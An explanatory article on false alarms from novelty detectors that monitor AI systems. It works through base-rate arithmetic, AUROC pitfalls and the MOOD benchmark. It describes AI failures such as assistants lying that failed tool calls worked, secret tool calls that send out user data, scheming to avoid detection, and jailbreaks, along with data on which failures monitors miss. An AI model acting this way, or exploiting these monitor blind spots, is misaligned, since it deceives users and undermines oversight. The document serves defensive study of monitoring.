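# False alarms and alarm fatigue when AI novelty detectors run at deployment scale

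## What a novelty detector flags, and which flags are false alarms

A novelty detector is a program that runs alongside an AI system and scores how much each input differs from a body of reference data, usually the data developers used to train or test the system. It flags any input whose score passes a set threshold. Machine-learning researchers mostly call these programs out-of-distribution detectors and have built them for image classifiers, aircraft landing aids and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The detectors are meant to catch the rare input that would lead the system to do something dangerous. But most unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and a system that handles millions of inputs a day receives many of them. The people who review the flags therefore spend nearly all their time on harmless cases and may stop looking carefully, a decline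 known as alarm fatigue.

Developers want a novelty detector because they can test a system in only a finite number of situations before release, and users then put it in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the possible uses are so diverse that nobody can design tests for every way a model might fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long-running tasks, then observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before it restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so testing has to go together with close monitoring.

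Monitoring for a failure nobody has described is awkward, since there is nothing specific to look for. A novelty detector gets round this by looking for the circumstances instead: it marks the point at which the system leaves the territory where anyone has checked its behaviour. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, illustrate the hope with an assistant that can call outside tools, for instance to add an item to a to-do list. In the training data every call succeeds. Then one fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. An error message is unlike anything in the reference data, so a detector has grounds to flag the conversation even though nobody warned it about lying assistants. (The illustration flatters the method: none of the monitors they tested caught more than about one in twenty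 conversations of this type.)

### From input to response

The detector takes a single prompt or a whole conversation, including the replies, and reduces it to one number. There are two common ways to do this.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a value of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations and treated high perplexity as a sign of novelty. They found that a handful of odd tokens in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation barely changes the score, because the score is an average.

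The alternative is to measure distance between activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a design for protecting software built on language models, averages the activations from the network's second-to-last layer into a vector f(x) and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the reference data:

d(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

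Here μ is the average vector of the reference examples and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, a small step in a direction where the examples hardly vary can add more distance than a large step in a direction where they vary widely. AdaptiveGuard computes the input's distance to a set of safe examples and to a set of unsafe ones, and flags the input if the smaller distance exceeds the threshold.

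Neither number measures novelty itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a distance score shows only whether an input produces unusual activations, and training gives a network no incentive to develop activations that its task doesn't require. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and the distance score separated the dog pictures from the familiar ones barely better than chance.

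Feng and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations would score above it and be flagged.

The operator decides what happens after a flag. The software can block the output, hand the request to a weaker model, log the case, or send it to a person. Anthropic already hands over requests routinely, though its flags come from safeguards against known kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains that many cybersecurity and biology queries go automatically to less capable models when those safeguards flag them. Logs allow analysis after the fact, which Anthropic also does when it looks for patterns of misuse. The effect of a mistaken flag depends on the response. A block denies the user an answer, and a handover gives them a somewhat worse one. Logging does little harm but comes too late to stop anything. A flag is an alarm only if a person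 has to judge or act on it, which takes that person's time and attention.

### Four rates

Suppose that a detector screens 10,000 inputs, with these invented results:

| Input | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | 9,700 | 97 | 9,603 |
| Harmless novelty | 290 | 203 | 87 |
| Dangerous novelty | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 306 | 9,694 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are dangerous, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of dangerous inputs that the detector flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-dangerous inputs that it flags, here 300 out of 9,990, or about 3%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are dangerous, here 6 out of 306, or just under 2%, so a reviewer will find, on average, one dangerous input in every 51 flags.

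The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which inputs are counted. On familiar inputs alone, it would be 97 out of 9,700, or 1%. The 1% that Feng and colleagues fixed in advance is a rate of this kind. A rate like this leaves out the middle row of the table, which accounts for two thirds of all the flags in this example.

### Mistakes, harmless novelty and dangerous novelty

The 97 flags in the top row are false alarms under any definition, because the detector marked familiar inputs as new. Perhaps a phrase was rare, the data were noisy, or the inputs were among the unusual but familiar ones that any usable threshold will flag. The operator bought the detector to catch dangerous novelty, which accounts for six of the flags.

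A flag on harmless novelty is a false alarm, even when the detector works as designed, because the operator who handles the flags is looking for danger. Feng and colleagues took 500 conversations in which the assistant had behaved well, from the same source as their reference data, and machine-translated them into Swahili, a language absent from those data. The translation kept the subject matter the same and introduced nothing dangerous. A monitor that added a distance score to a safety classifier's score flagged 98.4% of the translated conversations. It detected nearly all of the novelty, but every one of those flags was a false alarm.

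The distance score flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, while perplexity flagged only 10.9%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili examples to the distance score's reference data cut its rate to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the dangerous test sets. This is encouraging, but a new language is about the easiest kind of novelty to fix this way, because the 500 conversations share one obvious feature. Someone also has to check that the first flags are harmless before adding anything to the reference data.

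People who defend computer networks have known about this problem for years. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, distinguishes anomalies from malicious events. It notes that attacks are generally unusual, but that a system that flags everything unusual can produce far too many false positives, however accurately it finds anomalies. *Mind the Gap* (2020) describes an earlier analysis of intrusion detection, in which Sommer and Paxson named two of the main obstacles as the enormous variability of "normal" traffic and the gap between a detection and what it means for the people running the network. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same complaint about programs that watch for changes in the data reaching a deployed model, many of which don't consider whether a change harms the model's performance.

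### Novelty detectors and safety classifiers

AI companies already screen conversations with safety classifiers, also known as guard models. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests during an interaction. Developers train these classifiers on examples labelled safe or unsafe, so they learn to recognise the kinds of harm in those examples. A novelty detector needs no examples of harm. Feng and colleagues summarise the difference with two questions, "is this safe?" for the classifier and "is this something I've seen before?" for the detector.

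A novelty detector and a safety classifier can disagree in both directions. A well-known trick for extracting forbidden instructions from a chatbot is dangerous, and a good classifier will flag it, but a novelty detector with such tricks in its reference data treats it as familiar. AdaptiveGuard's rule of taking the smaller of two distances has this effect, since an input that closely resembles a known attack counts as familiar. Swahili small talk is the reverse case, because it is unfamiliar to the detector but harmless. The safety classifier that Feng and colleagues trained, used by itself, flagged none of the 500 translated conversations.

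A novelty detector and a safety classifier can read the same data. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic screens its model Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. A novelty detector can also compute a distance score from activations, but this probe checks them for signs of a known danger, so it is a safety classifier.

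Feng and colleagues add a weighted version of the detector's score to the classifier's score. The combined score catches more unforeseen failures than the classifier alone, but still fewer than half on average.

### Judging a detector by errors or by novelty

The table above has no row for familiar inputs that the system gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that operators want a monitor to stop wrong outputs, and that novelty is a poor stand-in for error because a model can handle a new input correctly and fail on one much like its training data. A novelty detector raises a false alarm in the first case and misses the error in the second. Novelty is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images by one step, a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, and it is unclear whether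 those images should count as new.

To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector. They knew which images came from the classifier's own dataset and which they had altered or brought in from elsewhere, so they could make the detector reject exactly the second group. They ran it on 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two neural networks. On pictures of things outside the classifier's categories, where any answer is wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors fell on familiar images. On blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Better novelty detection cannot remove these errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors on the wrong outputs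 they catch. The definition of a false alarm as a flag on something not dangerous already partly follows this approach.

Their proposal needs examples of wrong outputs to score against. Image benchmarks make these easy to find because every picture has a correct label, but nobody has a labelled collection of the failures AI developers fear most, which are the ones nobody has foreseen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which Guérin also co-wrote, points out that monitors exist for unforeseen hazards, and that developers who had examples of a hazard would normally put them into the training data. The researchers compared thresholds chosen with and without examples of the future threat, across 24 monitors and nine threats. Thresholds chosen with the examples did best, and the researchers warn against expecting comparable results without them.

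Feng and colleagues partly get around the problem by using known failures to stand in for new ones. Existing safety classifiers have learned from vast collections of known failures, and developers would probably train any newly published failure out of the next generation of models. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on data that excluded seven known kinds of failure, including sycophancy and scheming, and tested the monitors on those. This measures recall on failures absent from the monitors' training data. But the researchers already knew about these failures, so how far the result carries over to failures no one has thought of is a matter of judgement.

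More recent work from Guérin's group treats the two approaches as complements. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor compared simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. Another checked for likely errors by comparing the network's internal features with those from its past correct detections. On ordinary test images, each caught about a fifth of the network's errors, but the image monitor needlessly rejected 15% of all images and the error monitor under 7%. When the images contained moderate random noise, the network failed on 60% of them. The error monitor caught only about one in sixteen of these failures, and the image monitor caught them all only because it rejected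 every image. On the ordinary images, combining both monitors with a third that checked the aircraft's position and attitude stopped about half the errors but needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

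## Working out how many alarms will be false

An operator can estimate the number of false alarms before switching a detector on. The estimate needs the volume of traffic and three of the rates defined above: the base rate, recall and the false-alarm rate. Call these π, r and f, and let N be the number of inputs in a day. Then Nπ inputs are dangerous, and the detector flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) inputs are not dangerous, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

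precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given danger into the probability of danger given a flag. With the figures from the earlier table of 10,000 inputs (π = 0.001, r = 0.6, f = 0.03), it gives the same precision of just under 2%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged input is dangerous equal the odds for any input multiplied by r/f. In that table, the odds start at 1 to 999 and r/f is about 20, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 50. The detector affects the result only through r/f, which a low base rate can easily outweigh. If one input in a million is dangerous, only about one in 50,000 of the same detector's flags is correct.

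### Harmless novelty sets a floor

The false-alarm rate f is an average over two very different groups. Let h be the share of non-dangerous inputs that are new to the system, a the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, and b the rate on harmless novelty. Then:

f = (1 − h)a + hb

A developer can lower *a* by raising the threshold or building a better model of the familiar data, but *b* is high by design.

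In a larger invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 200,000 are novel but harmless and 10 are novel and dangerous. The detector flags 1% of familiar conversations and half of each novel kind. That makes about 98,000 flags on familiar conversations, 100,000 on harmless novel ones and 5 on dangerous ones. Of these roughly 198,005 daily flags, about 1 in 39,600 is on a dangerous conversation, and the detector misses the other 5 dangerous conversations.

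Suppose the developer now improves the detector on familiar inputs and nothing else changes:

| False-alarm rate on familiar inputs | Flags a day | Flags per dangerous conversation found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198,005 | 39,600 |
| 0.1% | 109,805 | 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,985 | 20,200 |
| 0 | 100,005 | 20,000 |

A hundredfold improvement only halves the number of flags. Even a detector that never flagged a familiar conversation would produce 100,005 flags. This detector flags dangerous and harmless novelty at the same rate, so its precision cannot exceed the share of novelty that is dangerous, here 10 in 200,010. Raising the threshold until it flags a quarter of each kind would halve both recall and the flags on novelty without changing the limit on precision. To exceed that limit, the operator has to make harmless things familiar to the detector, as Feng and colleagues did with their Swahili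 examples, or add evidence about danger.

Ten million conversations is modest by current standards. By mid-2025, when ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, people were sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In November 2026, OpenAI's head of consumer products put weekly users at 1.2 billion, as reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, that is roughly 4.3 billion messages a day, and a detector that checked every one with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 43 million false alarms a day.

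The share of traffic that is new is harder to estimate, but Google's search figures give a rough idea. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller put the share of queries that are new each day at 15%, and was surprised that it had neither fallen nor risen with the arrival of AI search. The share was 25% in 2007 and has stayed at 15% since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Google's marketing site, Think with Google, reports more than five trillion searches a year, so 15% would be about two billion new queries a day.

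That 15% probably overstates what a novelty detector would see. A query can be new to Google because of an odd wording, while a detector that compares activations may place it close to thousands of others. If the share in the invented example were 15% instead of 2%, the detector would raise about 835,000 flags a day, and 1 in 167,000 would be right. The more useful lesson is that the share stopped falling, although Google kept collecting queries. An operator shouldn't count on harmless novelty disappearing as the reference data grow. Some of it may come from people who already use the system: OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried six months after signing up. (A task that is new to a user may of course be old to the model.)

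### The same arithmetic in computer security

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that watches a computer network for intruders. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, contrary to what people in the field had thought. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces the problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they leave out the base rate, which here is how common the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

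Axelsson then imagined a small installation whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector would have a precision of 66%. If its recall fell to 70%, precision would still be 58%. But if its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and precision would drop to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that operators should judge a false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of harmless events.

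The detectors of the time did badly by this standard, and anomaly detectors did worst. Every anomaly detector in the published results that Axelsson compared had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the requirement, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the laboratory.

Axelsson also noticed that in an evaluation run for the US defence research agency DARPA, recall fell sharply when the testers introduced attacks the detectors had not met before, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the testers had changed the attacks but kept the harmless background traffic the same. If so, the evaluation contained hardly any harmless novelty, and its false-alarm rates measured only *a*. Axelsson could not check, because US export restrictions prevented access to the data.

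A decade later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that researchers had published a great deal on finding intrusions with machine learning, but hardly anyone ran such systems in practice. They blamed variable traffic, the difficulty of interpreting anomalies, and the consequences of errors. A false intrusion alarm uses up an analyst's time, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. Citing Axelsson, they noted that even a very small false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are different. Spam filters do well partly because they have plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail.

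Neither work proves that a novelty detector for AI systems must fail. Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, which he called subjective, and language models give today's detectors much richer information than log records did. But the base rate has not improved. Axelsson expected it to fall, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. It also falls for an AI service whose ordinary traffic grows faster than its dangerous traffic.

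### Precision does not carry over

Bayes' rule is old, but people rarely get to check its predictions on a working detector, because they usually can't tell which of its flags are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could. Their detector searched the prices of a stock-market future for sudden moves, in order to find the moments of important economic announcements. Official calendars showed which moments were real. They ran the same detector on three sets of time windows:

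| Windows searched | Base rate | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays, for jobs reports | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month, for inflation reports | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

Averaging the detector's results on the first two sets would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the third. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, and the actual precision was 18.3%.

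Because of a bug, the detector compared price moves over two minutes with the typical variation over one second, so a threshold that looked strict flagged about 36% of ordinary windows. Nobody could have found the bug by testing on the Federal Reserve meetings, because that set contained no ordinary windows. An operator can learn almost nothing about false alarms from a test set made up almost entirely of real cases. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues with a base rate of 2%, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3% and a corrected one had 88.2%, although both thresholds looked strict.

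The close match between 17.7% and 18.3% makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the prediction used the detector's recall on the third set, which an operator would not know beforehand. But guessing the recall adds only a small error. With the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve meetings, the formula gives about 23%, still far closer to the truth than 95.5%. The experiment covers one simple detector and one financial market, so its percentages don't apply to AI systems, but the effect of the base rate does. A novelty detector with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 98% on a benchmark where half the examples are dangerous. If only one example in a million is dangerous, its precision falls to 1 in 20,000.

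Even this is optimistic for a novelty detector, because it assumes that f stays the same from benchmark to deployment. The false-alarm rate depends on h, the share of harmless inputs that are new, and h can change from week to week. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a rise in false alarms on newer inputs for language models that check scientific papers for invented references. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the main test, which came mostly from 2021–2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, after its training data ended. These papers were harmless but new to the model, which treated unfamiliarity as a sign of fabrication. Two models with more recent training data showed almost no increase, though they may have seen those papers in training.

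A supplier who quotes only a single precision figure for a detector leaves out most of what a buyer needs. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose that tests of defences against deepfake fraud should report precision together with the base rate used to calculate it. A report on a novelty detector should also state the assumed share of harmless novelty.

### Many checks on one task

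A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event, which turned a million records into 100,000 chances of a false alarm. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a detector can check each step. If it flags a harmless step with probability f, and the steps are independent, then the probability that a harmless task of k steps raises at least one flag is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With a 5% rate per step and ten steps, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Longer tasks fare much worse:

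| Rate per step | Harmless tasks flagged, 10 steps | Harmless tasks flagged, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To keep the rate for a 100-step task at 1%, a developer needs a rate per step of about 0.01%.

Steps of the same task are rarely independent. An agent that works in an unusual programming language may look unfamiliar at every step, while most other tasks raise no flags. A 5% rate per step flags 5% of harmless tasks if each task raises a flag at all ten steps or at none, and 50% if no task raises more than one flag. The average is half a flag per harmless task in every case. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't change the workload if reviewers judge each flag separately, but it can greatly reduce the workload if they judge each task once.

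Repeated checks also improve recall when a task has more than one dangerous step. If a detector has a 50% chance of catching each dangerous step, independently of the others, it will flag a task with three such steps 87.5% of the time. Repeated checks add almost nothing when an agent takes a single dangerous step after 99 ordinary ones.

A developer can avoid some of this by setting the false-alarm rate for whole tasks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored each run of an AI agent by its most unusual step, measured by how far the model's activations lay from those in successful runs. They set the threshold so that 10% of successful runs would exceed it. This accounts for the many chances for a false alarm within a run, but only for runs about as long as those used to set the threshold, since a longer run has more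 chances to produce an extreme step. If users start giving the agent longer jobs, false alarms will rise even if each step is as ordinary as before.

### When the base rate is unknown

Nobody knows the base rate π of the failures that novelty detectors are supposed to catch, but an operator can put an upper limit on it. Suppose reviewers examine n conversations chosen at random from all traffic and find nothing dangerous. The probability of this result is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving gives π ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 sampled conversations are all harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3 in 10,000.

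An upper limit of 3 dangerous conversations in 10,000 is a weak guarantee for a large service, because at 10 million conversations a day it allows up to 3,000 dangerous ones. To show that fewer than one in a million is dangerous, reviewers would have to read three million conversations and find no dangerous ones. They would also have to recognise every dangerous conversation they read. If they notice only half, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of conversations read.

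Sampling the flags takes less reviewing than sampling all conversations. If reviewers judge 1,000 randomly chosen flags and all are false, precision is below 0.3% with the same confidence. In the invented example, where the detector flags about 2% of traffic and has a recall of 50%, this limits the base rate to about 1.2 in 10,000, which is tighter than the limit from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. But this limit depends on the assumed recall. If the real recall on some unforeseen danger is 5%, the limit is ten times higher, and if the detector never flags the danger, sampling flags can't limit its base rate at all.

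Precision in the invented example is therefore a range, from zero to 1 in 133, because the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. Published tests can use the same approach. Kim and colleagues worked out the precision of their reference checkers for base rates from 1% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 48% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, would have a precision of about 9% at a 1% base rate and 33% at a 5% base rate.

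The number of false alarms is much less uncertain than precision. When danger is rare, nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the total is close to Nf whatever the base rate. In the example, the detector raises about 198,000 flags a day if no conversations are dangerous and about 199,500 if 3,000 are. An operator who has measured f on real traffic can plan for the load without knowing π.

### Dangerous cases that come in clusters

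The rule of three treats each conversation as a separate draw with the same chance of danger, but dangerous cases may well arrive together. For example, a user might find a way round a model's safeguards and post it online, or an update might give every copy of an agent the same new fault. A random sample from last month can still support an upper limit on that month's base rate, but it is poor evidence about next month's.

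The day may be the better unit for that forecast. If a service has run for 30 days without an outbreak, the rule of three puts the chance of one on any given day below about 10%. The millions of harmless conversations in those 30 days barely tighten this limit, because they aren't millions of independent chances for an outbreak. Samples from a few users have the same problem. If 10,000 reviewed conversations come from 500 people, and each person's conversations are much alike, the evidence is closer to 500 cases than to 10,000.

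Clusters also make an average precision misleading. Suppose the invented service normally has no dangerous conversations, and then has 10,000 in one day. On a normal day, all 198,000 flags are false. On the day of the outbreak, about 1 in 40 is correct, and a reviewer who reads a few hundred at random will almost certainly find several of these. But the number of flags rises by only 2.5%, so a chart of daily flags would hardly change, and the operator would notice the outbreak only if someone were still reading the flags.

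### What a rarely correct flag is worth

A detector can be useful even if only one in 39,600 of its flags is right. In the example, a random conversation has a one in a million chance of being dangerous, and a flag raises that chance about 25-fold. A team that can read 1,000 conversations a day would find a dangerous one about every 40 days by reading flagged conversations, and about every 1,000 days by reading at random. But about 400 dangerous conversations would take place during those 40 days, and the team would have read only one of them. Improving the detector on familiar inputs could raise this increase to 50-fold at most, because 2% of the traffic is new and the detector cannot distinguish dangerous new inputs from harmless ones.

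Reading a flag is worthwhile if the harm it may prevent, multiplied by the chance that the flag is right, outweighs the effort of reading it. In the example, preventing one dangerous outcome has to be worth more than 39,600 readings. Preventing help with a mass-casualty weapon could be worth that much effort, but preventing a rude reply clearly isn't.

Which of two detectors is better also depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. The base rate multiplies every detector's odds equally, so the detector with the highest r/f has the highest precision at any base rate, but it may not be the best choice. Suppose 200 of 10,000 references are invented, the 2% base rate that Kim and colleagues regard as realistic for a scientific conference. At the rates they measured, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find about 95 of the 200, with 490 false alarms. Its precision would be about 16%, the best of the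 independent tools they tested. Claude Opus 4.7 would find about 181, with roughly 1,510 false alarms, for a precision of about 11%. That is about 12 extra false alarms for each additional invented reference found, which a conference might accept, but only if it had enough volunteers to check them.

At a 10% false-alarm rate, Naagarajan and Streif's detector for AI agents has a precision of 25% if 5% of agent runs fail and 6% if 1% do. They would therefore use its scores to rank runs for human review, with the most suspicious first, but not to replace that review.

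The objection holds for a detector whose r/f is close to 1. Some of the small language models that Kim and colleagues tested flagged more than 95% of all references, so they caught nearly every invented one, but their flags carried almost no information. A novelty detector's flags can be just as uninformative even if it flags far less. Feng and colleagues' monitors, for instance, caught at most about 5% of the lies about failed tool calls. If harmless novelty pushes such a monitor's overall false-alarm rate above that figure, a flagged conversation is less likely to contain such a lie than one picked at random.

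## Measuring a detector's errors before relying on it

To predict precision and workload, an operator needs a detector's recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold it will actually use. Published tests often omit these. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews how researchers score novelty detectors for images and finds that every paper reviewed reported the summary figure AUROC. Many papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes two large benchmark suites that report both figures, one for everyday photographs and one for medical images. It also notes that methods that do well on the photographs often fail on the medical images, so a detector's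 rank on other data is weak evidence of its rank on the operator's own.

### AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% recall

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the detector's threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In most tests of novelty detectors, the positives are new inputs and the negatives are familiar ones, so flagging harmless novelty counts as a success.

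AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator can use only a small part of that range. Suppose a service with 10 million conversations a day can tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 1,000 a day. The part of the curve up to that rate contributes at most 0.0001 to the AUROC. One detector could catch 90% of dangerous inputs within that range and another none, yet their AUROCs would differ by less than 0.0001 if their curves were the same everywhere else.

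Two hypothetical detectors show how much the figures can differ. Detector A scores 90% of dangerous inputs above every harmless input and the rest below every harmless input. Detector B scores 10% of harmless inputs above every dangerous input and the rest below every dangerous input.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% recall | 100% | 10% |
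| Recall at 1 false alarm in 10,000 | 90% | 0% |

AUROC can't distinguish the two detectors, and the one that is useless to this operator has the lower false-alarm rate at 95% recall. An operator with a tight budget will never set a threshold loose enough to reach that recall. Even a false-alarm rate of 4%, which looks low, would mean 400,000 false alarms a day at this service.

The figure's usual name, FPR@95 (for false-positive rate), is also ambiguous. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers differ in which inputs they count as positives. If new inputs are the positives, the figure is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of new ones. If familiar inputs are the positives, it is the share of new inputs missed when the detector lets 95% of familiar ones through. With dangerous inputs treated as the new ones, detector A scores 100% under the first definition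 and 10% under the second, while detector B scores 10% and 100%, respectively.

Real detectors show similar but less extreme gaps. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built novelty detectors from the activations of six language models, using only safe examples, and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and known attacks. On one model, two detectors had AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.917, but at a 5% false-alarm rate one caught 43% of the unsafe examples and the other 58%. At the same rate, the best novelty detector for each model caught between 36% and 73%. A 5% rate allows 500 times as many false alarms as a budget of one in 10,000.

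Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve because it responds to the base rate, but that base rate is the test set's. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that spots early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that neither area on its own reflects the burden of false alarms.

Benchmarks also tend to use a different threshold for each set of novel inputs, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, but an operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what will arrive. The researchers recommend setting the threshold without using the novel inputs in the test, then keeping it for every test set.

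### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues follow that recommendation in MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark behind their results on lying assistants and Swahili conversations. They trained their monitors on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 534,000 general examples of following instructions. The seven kinds of failure that they held out for testing were:

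- jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request
- false reports about tools that failed or did not exist
- secret tool calls, such as emailing a user's data to a third party
- code with security holes
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- controlling replies, which push users into actions that harm them.

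The researchers set one threshold for each monitor so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations. The table shows recall at that threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model from Google.

| Unsafe conversations | Safety classifier alone | With distance score | With distance score and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
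| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both novelty detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, including the familiar kinds in the first row. Over the seven held-out failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of that gain came from jailbreaks and scheming, and the combined monitor still missed nearly all the insecure code and tool misuse.

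The high recall on controlling replies is somewhat suspect, because this failure was probably less new to the monitors than the others. The researchers had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure. It usually found matches in well under 5% of the sampled data, but in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most matches to the searching model's mistakes, but the activations for controlling replies also lay close to those for familiar conversations.

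How much the novelty detectors help depends on the threshold. Feng and colleagues repeated the test at three false-alarm rates on familiar conversations. Adding the distance score raised average recall by 12 percentage points at 2%, by 6 points at 1%, and by only 1 point at 0.5%. The trend is discouraging for anyone who needs a much lower rate, but MOOD is too small to test a rate of one in 10,000, at which its 2,160 conversations would produce an average of about 0.2 false alarms.

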